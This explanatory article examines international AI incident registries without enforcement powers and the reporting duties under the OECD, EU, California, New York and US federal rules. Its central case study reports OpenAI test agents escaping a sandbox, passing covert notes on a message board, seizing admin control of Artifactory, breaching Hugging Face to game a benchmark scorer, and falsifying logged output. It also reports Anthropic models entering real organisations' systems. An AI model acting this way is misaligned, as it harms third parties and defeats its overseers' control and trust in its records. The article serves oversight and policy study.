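# International registries of AI incidents and dangerous capability findings that have no enforcement powers

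## What these registries are

An international registry of AI incidents and dangerous capability findings is a standing body that collects reports of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and results from tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Its staff check these reports and results, assess them individually and together, and inform the governments, companies and others who can act on them. A registry without enforcement powers cannot require reports, inspect laboratories, order changes or punish anyone. No body appears to have done this whole job by early December 2026. Public databases, national authorities, testing institutes and scientific panels did parts of it, and several governments had proposed something larger.

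### Events and test results

Much of the vocabulary for events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using one or more AI systems, or from their malfunction. The harm may be injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to an incident.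 A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard rather than a separate category.

Some of the clarifications after the definitions are important for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Harm can arise during development, before anyone outside the company has used the system. Malfunctions caused by interactions between several AI systems count. A "series of events" can include small incidents that add up to a serious one. How likely harm must be to count as "plausible" remains open, and Perset and Aranda left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

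A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done so in use. It fits the OECD's terms badly. One could stretch "circumstance" to cover it, but the reporting form the OECD built on these definitions has fields for the type of harm and the severity of the impact, as the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains. A laboratory test usually involves no harm or impact to report.

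A registry needs both test results and incident reports. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability before it causes harm, but they leave open whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. Incidents show how models behave in real use, but only after someone has been harmed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests other organisations' models, found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company, it cited this result and wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A registry would have needed both kinds of evidence to include the warning and its confirmation.

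### Four jobs and no powers

A registry first collects reports. These may come from developers, which train AI models; from deployers, which use the models in their own products or operations; from evaluators, which test models they did not train; and from victims, public authorities and the press. The choice of sources largely determines what a registry can record. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks incidents that the media report, so it can record an incident only after a journalist has learned of it. The OECD plans to add submissions from other people.

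Staff then have to make the reports comparable. Two organisations may describe the same event with different names, start dates and units, without realising it is the same event. Staff must match the reports, settle which model was involved and record what remains in dispute.

Staff next assess each report for reliability and seriousness. They then look for combined risks, which become visible only when someone considers several findings, incidents, models or shared suppliers together. For example, a flaw in a widely used program may look minor to the company that finds it, but more serious to someone who also has a test result showing that models can exploit flaws of that type and a list of the laboratories that run the program.

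The last job of these registries is to share what they find. A published summary is enough for some findings, but others, such as unrepaired weaknesses, should go first to the people who can repair them.

The registry lacks several powers that regulators commonly have. It cannot require a developer to file a report or to answer questions about one already filed. It has no right to enter premises, copy logs, interview staff or test a model without the owner's consent. It cannot order a company to pause a training run, withdraw a product or fix a fault, and it cannot fine or prosecute. Its members, however, may have all of these powers. A member government can make reporting a legal duty at home, send in its own inspectors, fine a company that conceals an accident, and pass what it learns to the registry. A report that reaches the registry may well have begun as a legal obligation in a member's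 territory.

A registry differs from some institutions that resemble it. A licensing authority makes binding decisions in advance about who may train or release a model, while a registry has no power to grant or refuse permission. An accident investigator reconstructs the cause of a single event, often with a legal right to the evidence. A registry depends on such investigations and compares their results across cases. A list of models records which systems exist and who made them, which helps in matching reports, but it does not record what the systems have done. A one-off scientific report describes what was known when it was finished, whereas registry staff revisit old entries when new evidence changes their meaning.

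### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own using software tools. The breach was a containment failure, meaning that a model in testing or training reached systems its developer intended to close to it. It was also an incident under the OECD's definition, which counts financial and reputational damage to organisations as harm to property. The published evidence comes almost entirely from the two companies and from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access, and it took until late August to accumulate.

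The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and ran the test in an environment it believed it had isolated from the internet.

OpenAI traced the first signs to May in its technical report of 26 August. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, JFrog's package-management program, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI discovered the next day that the agents had gained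 administrator control of the program, took it offline, and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Even within one company, different people had different pieces of information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or see its significance, although colleagues had watched an agent use one in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Each sign was at least a hazard by the OECD's definition. As far as the published accounts show, the only information that left OpenAI before the attack was the report of a software flaw, which went to the software's maker.

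By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset-server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, expelled the attacker and told the public on 16 July. By then it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the whole campaign, but it did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was still working out whether the attacker had reached customer data. A shared collection of capability findings might have helped by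 narrowing the field to models that could sustain an operation of this length, but it could hardly have identified an unreleased research model that nobody outside OpenAI had tested.

OpenAI read the disclosure as a customer, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had touched OpenAI's own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August, dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a security alarm led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but they still did not connect it to the intrusion. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.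 Its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The size of the operation became public on 26 August, when OpenAI released its technical report and two outside groups released theirs: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the ExploitGym runs had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

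These are the best figures available, but they rest on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and on material that OpenAI supplied. The company chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It could remove non-public information, although the three researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had no access to the main model. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had falsified some of the recorded output, apparently as small trials of the technique. There was also far too much to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

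Their findings still changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face gave a similar explanation in its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face said the agent had inferred that the site might host reference solutions, and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. Wijk and colleagues agreed about the cheating but found a different main purpose. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because a laboratory that knew only the July explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers. A registry entry that nobody revised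 after July would still give that weaker explanation.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* gives Hugging Face's later tally as 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face from 11 July. These dates can both be right because Hugging Face started counting when the attacker left OpenAI's test environment and took over a third party's system as a base. Hugging Face says the attacker spent about two and a half days inside its own systems. METR's figure of 700 agents describes the same attack, but nobody can convert between agents and actions without both sets of logs.

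Other parties saw less. JFrog learned of a flaw in its product five days before the attack began, and on 27 July it published its own account of the security findings, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). OpenAI has said that its agents also used accounts on four other services during the attack, one as a relay and another to store data. On 31 August the OECD's monitor carried an entry, *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), about nine previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's models had found in Artifactory. The monitor labelled the matter a hazard on the ground that no harm had yet occurred, although agents had by then used flaws in Artifactory on their way into Hugging Face.

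A registry probably would not have helped much in identifying the attacker. The two companies combined their evidence within four days of Hugging Face's disclosure, and Hugging Face, which had found OpenAI's server name, might have identified the attacker alone. A registry could have been more useful in the weeks before the attack. On 13 May, an agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used such tokens to set up a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that ties the 26 May activity to the July attack. Still, Hugging Face could have learned from a near-miss report at the end of May that test agents were acting on its platform without permission, some six weeks before the break-in. Someone at OpenAI would first have had to notice what the agents were doing there, and the published accounts do not establish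 that anyone had.

The parties also could not tell whether the breach was an isolated case. The terms that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI excluded that question, but there are signs of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's statement that Anthropic, another leading developer, had reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. It adds that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR asked the companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Each company can keep a log for its own models, but somebody has to compare the logs to find out whether agents at different companies fail in the same way.

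## Where the reports come from

The company logs that METR asked for would record what developers notice about their own models. Others hold much of the remaining evidence. Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, and California's emergency officials learned of it from public statements. A registry that cannot demand reports depends on what these parties must disclose by law, choose to disclose, or tell journalists.

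### Databases built from the news

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents both start from press coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 by mid-2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors send in an article they happen to have read, but some run keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the press in other languages. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a discrete incident, and by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Its definition covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" involving AI.

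The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger and mostly automatic. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or neither. At the same date it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears months later may enter as a new event. The monitor also picks up general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in 2025 that linked chatbots with self-harm and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

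Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before either database can include it. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of all cases survived each filter, only one in 64 would pass all six. A chatbot reply that shocks an English-speaking user and goes viral gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because no single victim can afford a court case and no journalist writes about it.

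Containment failures inside a laboratory also rarely reach the public databases, because outsiders cannot see them and the insiders who can may have little reason to tell the press. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds that these databases lack industry and government backing, and often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast this with an American directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

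### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must report any "serious incident", meaning a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Wei and Heim think this arrangement suits severe AI incidents generally, because it lets a government decide early whether to respond.

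Article 73 will produce few reports for some time, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 55, which is more relevant to frontier models, obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. Deployers have no duty under Article 55. A bank that sees a general-purpose model misbehave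 in its own systems may tell the developer, but the article does not require it to tell the AI Office.

Reports under each duty go to a different recipient. National authorities must notify the European Commission of incidents reported to them under Article 73, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. They also object that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. A capability finding alone does not trigger either duty.

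### Duties in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text that the California Legislature passed requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours.

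The definition is narrow. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists three triggers:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results

The Act's fourth trigger requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage.

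SB 53 also requires something close to a report of capability findings. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are unusually valuable because they may cover models the public has never seen. They are confidential, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need may read them.

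Little of this material is likely to reach a registry. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act does not list any foreign or international recipients. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the Legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. Registry staff could read whatever part of that report becomes public, up to a year after the events.

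From January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues group the act with SB 53 because it covers a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and because it requires no public disclosure.

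The number of other jurisdictions with such rules depends on what counts as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found none outside the EU, California and New York in May 2026. Wei and Heim also list South Korea and China, as of November 2025. The Chinese rule they cite requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems, which is quite different from requiring companies to report accidents.

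### The federal government

No US federal law or regulation requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress and that the industry still largely regulates itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems. It does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines.

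In October the administration went further, still without a statute. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting it chose Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, to work out how laboratories would report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts these steps and sees them as a sign that incident reporting is becoming a concrete part of federal policy. Lee and Hedlin note that the Force is not a regulator. It can ask for reports, and a company may well find it unwise to refuse, but neither commentary identifies a penalty for not reporting.

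A day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises its operator's controls. This includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agencies define control near misses separately and provide channels for sharing both kinds of event with them. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter, and find the root cause.

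This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and probably the improvised message board at OpenAI some weeks earlier, but no law requires companies to follow it.

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach had not met the SB 53 threshold, so California's reporting duty did not apply. He described similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and said the state knew about all of them because the companies had chosen to disclose them (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, asked whether any reports had yet arrived through the state's portal. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the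 companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53.

Accounts differ on why the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In the statute, however, that exclusion applies only to the deception trigger. The other triggers were not met because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. One could try to argue that the deception trigger applied, since some agents had falsified their recorded output during a test of hacking rather than honesty, but one would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

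A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair point about ordinary hacking, which other laws cover, but a weaker one about an intrusion that an AI developer's own agents carried out, because that event shows how a frontier model behaves outside its developer's control. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

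OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, treats this as only a partial success. EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. European officials may therefore have known of the breach without being able to tell another laboratory what to fix.

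### What developers volunteer

Voluntary disclosure supplied most of what the public knows about containment failures in 2026, and one disclosure can prompt another. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model was told in its instructions that it had no connection. The organisations it broke into had names very similar to those in the test.

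Anthropic had apparently missed all three cases until it had a reason to look. Other developers may have similar events in their logs. KQED observed in July that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers might still have incidents to disclose, though they had reported none, and Meta has since published incidents of its own. A company that has disclosed one case may not have disclosed them all. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that ties OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

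Late detection also delays compulsory reports. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, as Hoefer recounts. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so a developer could report such an event more than two months after it happened and still meet the deadline. A registry would need to record when an event occurred, when the developer found it and when the report arrived. Otherwise, an event that was detected late could appear to have been reported promptly.

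Developers also exchange some information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an agreement between developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It is unclear how much they use it.

### What evaluators find

Evaluators are the main outside source of capability findings. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute published its own assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

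Outside investigators depend on developers for access. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside auditors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI invited them and they accepted its conditions. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the damage. Their report is therefore much more informative about the agents than about OpenAI.

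Money limits the public evaluators too. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford University figures showing that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Yet the main American testing agency, CAISSI in the Department of Commerce, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the best technical experts in China work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

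The reporting duties described above fall on the organisations that make or use AI, so an evaluator that finds something alarming usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. Wei and Heim suggest that such findings may need their own reporting channel, because experts and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) discover weaknesses that users never encounter, and would file different information than an injured member of the public would.

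### Deployers, users and victims

People who encounter a system in use notice problems that testers miss. Wei and Heim use pesticides as an example of wide coverage, since they can harm both the worker who sprays a field and the family that eats the crop. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments contribute reports. General-purpose AI reaches at least as many kinds of people. Yet not every developer gives users a way to report harm, and Wei and Heim found that the existing forms do not always include a question about what happened.

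Extra sources are useful even when one source supplies most reports. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration learned of an estimated 91 per cent of them. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent already filed by others. Similarly, a cloud provider or customer could give an AI registry more detail about an event that the developer has already reported.

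Victims have the strongest reason to report an incident, but they can do so only if they know what happened to them. Hugging Face had security staff who could detect and expel an intruder. Snow told the California hearing that the year's incidents had reached businesses "that had no idea that this was happening". The Philadelphia police had no apparent reason to suspect that an AI model had sent the tip they received. California's portal accepts reports from the public, but victims who cannot tell that an AI system was involved will not think to use it.

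Some harm is too private for this kind of reporting. OpenAI has said that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots mishandled several million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, while the AIID had 12 matching entries for that year. For such harm, they recommend using surveys and data from the companies that run the services.

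### Employees

An employee may know about a containment failure that the company has not understood or does not want to disclose. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work at large developers involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). A plaintiff who wins under these rules can recover attorney's fees.

Many of the people who first notice a problem may fall outside this protection. On-call staff at OpenAI handled the 27 June alarm, and it is at least arguable whether their jobs count as assessing risk. Contractors are more clearly excluded, because the California Legislature removed them from the bill before it passed. At Anthropic, an outside partner ran the tests that went wrong, and its employees appear to have no protection under the Act if they report what they saw.

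A registry could accept confidential reports from such people, but only a national or state law can protect them from dismissal or a lawsuit.

### What nine other industries found

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare all these channels. They studied reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and identified seven choices that the designer of any system has to make:

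- policy goal: learning how to prevent a recurrence, or holding someone accountable for harm
- actors: who sends the reports and who receives them
- type of incident: safety, rights or security
- level of risk: a hazard in the system, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, or actual harm
- enforcement: voluntary or mandatory reporting
- anonymity: open, confidential or anonymous reporters
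- action afterwards: sharing information, publishing it, auditing the company, or regulatory action

Because a registry has no enforcement powers, some items on this list are already decided, and it is better suited to learning than to accountability. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them.

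Aviation is the best case for separating the body that receives reports from the one that regulates. The FAA regulates airlines, but it has the space agency NASA run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Railways copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so a trusted recipient without powers is evidently not enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines, because AI companies compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

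Compulsory reporting has had measurable effects in other fields. One analysis attributes 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration, to device makers with a legal duty to file. In cybersecurity, a study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. The definition of a reportable breach also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13 per cent in states that required companies to report these thefts too.

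These findings come from the United States, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits. The findings still point towards a mixture of channels. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent agency to investigate serious cases.

### GovAI's remedies

According to GovAI, existing regimes do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious failures, investigates them independently or uses the results to improve safety across the industry. Several jurisdictions had reporting rules in 2026, but the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, victims and developers' announcements.

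GovAI makes seven recommendations. It says lawmakers should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and the preservation of specified data. They should test "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences for a company that reports early and candidly. They should also require developers to plan repairs, and someone should check that developers make those repairs and that the lessons reach other companies.

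The first two changes would have mattered most in the Hugging Face case, because they could have made OpenAI's warnings in May and June reportable. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder sooner.

A wide duty to report near misses could also overwhelm officials. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI is similar, the law would need a careful threshold to limit trivial reports. Most industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting. GovAI's safe harbour addresses the concern about punishment, though it may be hard to write. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff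 or prosecutor as it is to another laboratory. In a survey of American physicians, 72 per cent said that they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

All seven recommendations need a government with legal authority. A registry could help spread the lessons, but it would depend on its members to pass the laws and forward the results.

| Source | Duty and deadline | Coverage | Blind spot |
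|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | None | Public events, mostly in English | Diffuse harm; failures inside laboratories |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority; 2 to 15 days; main high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Near misses; capability findings |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | AI Office; without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days for signatories | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Deployers' observations; no routine sharing across the industry |
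| California, SB 53 | Cal OES; 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if lives are at risk | Catastrophic harm, death or injury, some deception; summaries of internal risk | Breaches without injury or catastrophic damage; little public information |
| New York, RAISE Act | State office; 72 hours, from 2027 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Lesser incidents; no public disclosure |
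| US federal channels | Voluntary; no statutory deadline | Control incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Whatever a company keeps to itself |
| Developers' voluntary reports | None | Detailed accounts of internal failures | Events the company missed or withheld |
| Evaluators | Usually none | Dangerous capabilities before harm occurs | Models and records they cannot reach |
| Deployers and users | Some duties for high-risk systems in the EU | Behaviour in ordinary use | Causes inside the model; private harm |
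| Victims | No AI-specific duty; California accepts public reports | Direct evidence of damage | Harm they do not notice or cannot trace to AI |
| Employees | None; partial protection in California | Warnings known only inside a company | Contractors and staff without protection |

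## Making reports comparable and counting them

A registry that drew on all these sources would often receive several accounts of one event in different terms, like the accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Staff would have to put the accounts into a common form and decide which ones describe the same event before they could count events.

### The OECD's common form

Any country can adopt the OECD's reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AIID. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to cover missing information, such as who submitted the report and how much harm occurred.

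Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as direct cause or contributing factor
- the submitter's role and affiliation
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The optional criteria include the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Reporters often do not know these details. Hugging Face, for example, could have completed the seven mandatory fields on 16 July but could not have named the model. Registry staff still need the details to recognise when two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to make more fields mandatory, so a registry could require developers to give the version and date, and leave both optional for everyone else.

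A shared form is less useful if people mean different things by "incident". The definition used by AIAAIC, another public repository, covers only an event that "becomes public", as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). A containment failure that a company keeps to itself cannot meet that definition, though it may well meet the OECD's. There are also now so many schemes for classifying harms that researchers publish studies that try to combine them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

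*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on 21 studies of American systems for reporting adverse events, which are harmful outcomes from products already in use. It recommends that an AI reporting system begin with a narrow, clearly defined set of serious events. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which monitors the safety of medical products, began narrowly and expanded later. Under the paper's proposal, developers would have to report the most serious events, and anyone could report lesser ones voluntarily. This is weaker than GovAI's proposed duty to report near misses, but it should give staff more consistent records at the start.

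### Matching reports to events

Event Registry, which groups articles for the OECD's monitor, processes more than 150,000 a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. At the AIID, editors read each new report and decide whether it belongs to an existing incident. Headlines can mislead them. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one headline gave the number of workers treated as 54 and another gave the number sent to hospital as 24.

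Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could do part of the editors' work. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the AIID. Their software converts the title and description of each report and incident into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the incidents by how similar their embeddings are to that of a new report. An editor would choose from the top of the ranking.

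The best model placed the correct incident in the top three for 98.2 per cent of the test reports. With titles alone, the figure was 77.2 per cent, and a standard keyword search reached 58.4 per cent. The researchers ran everything on one workstation with a consumer graphics card, so cost should not prevent a registry from using the method.

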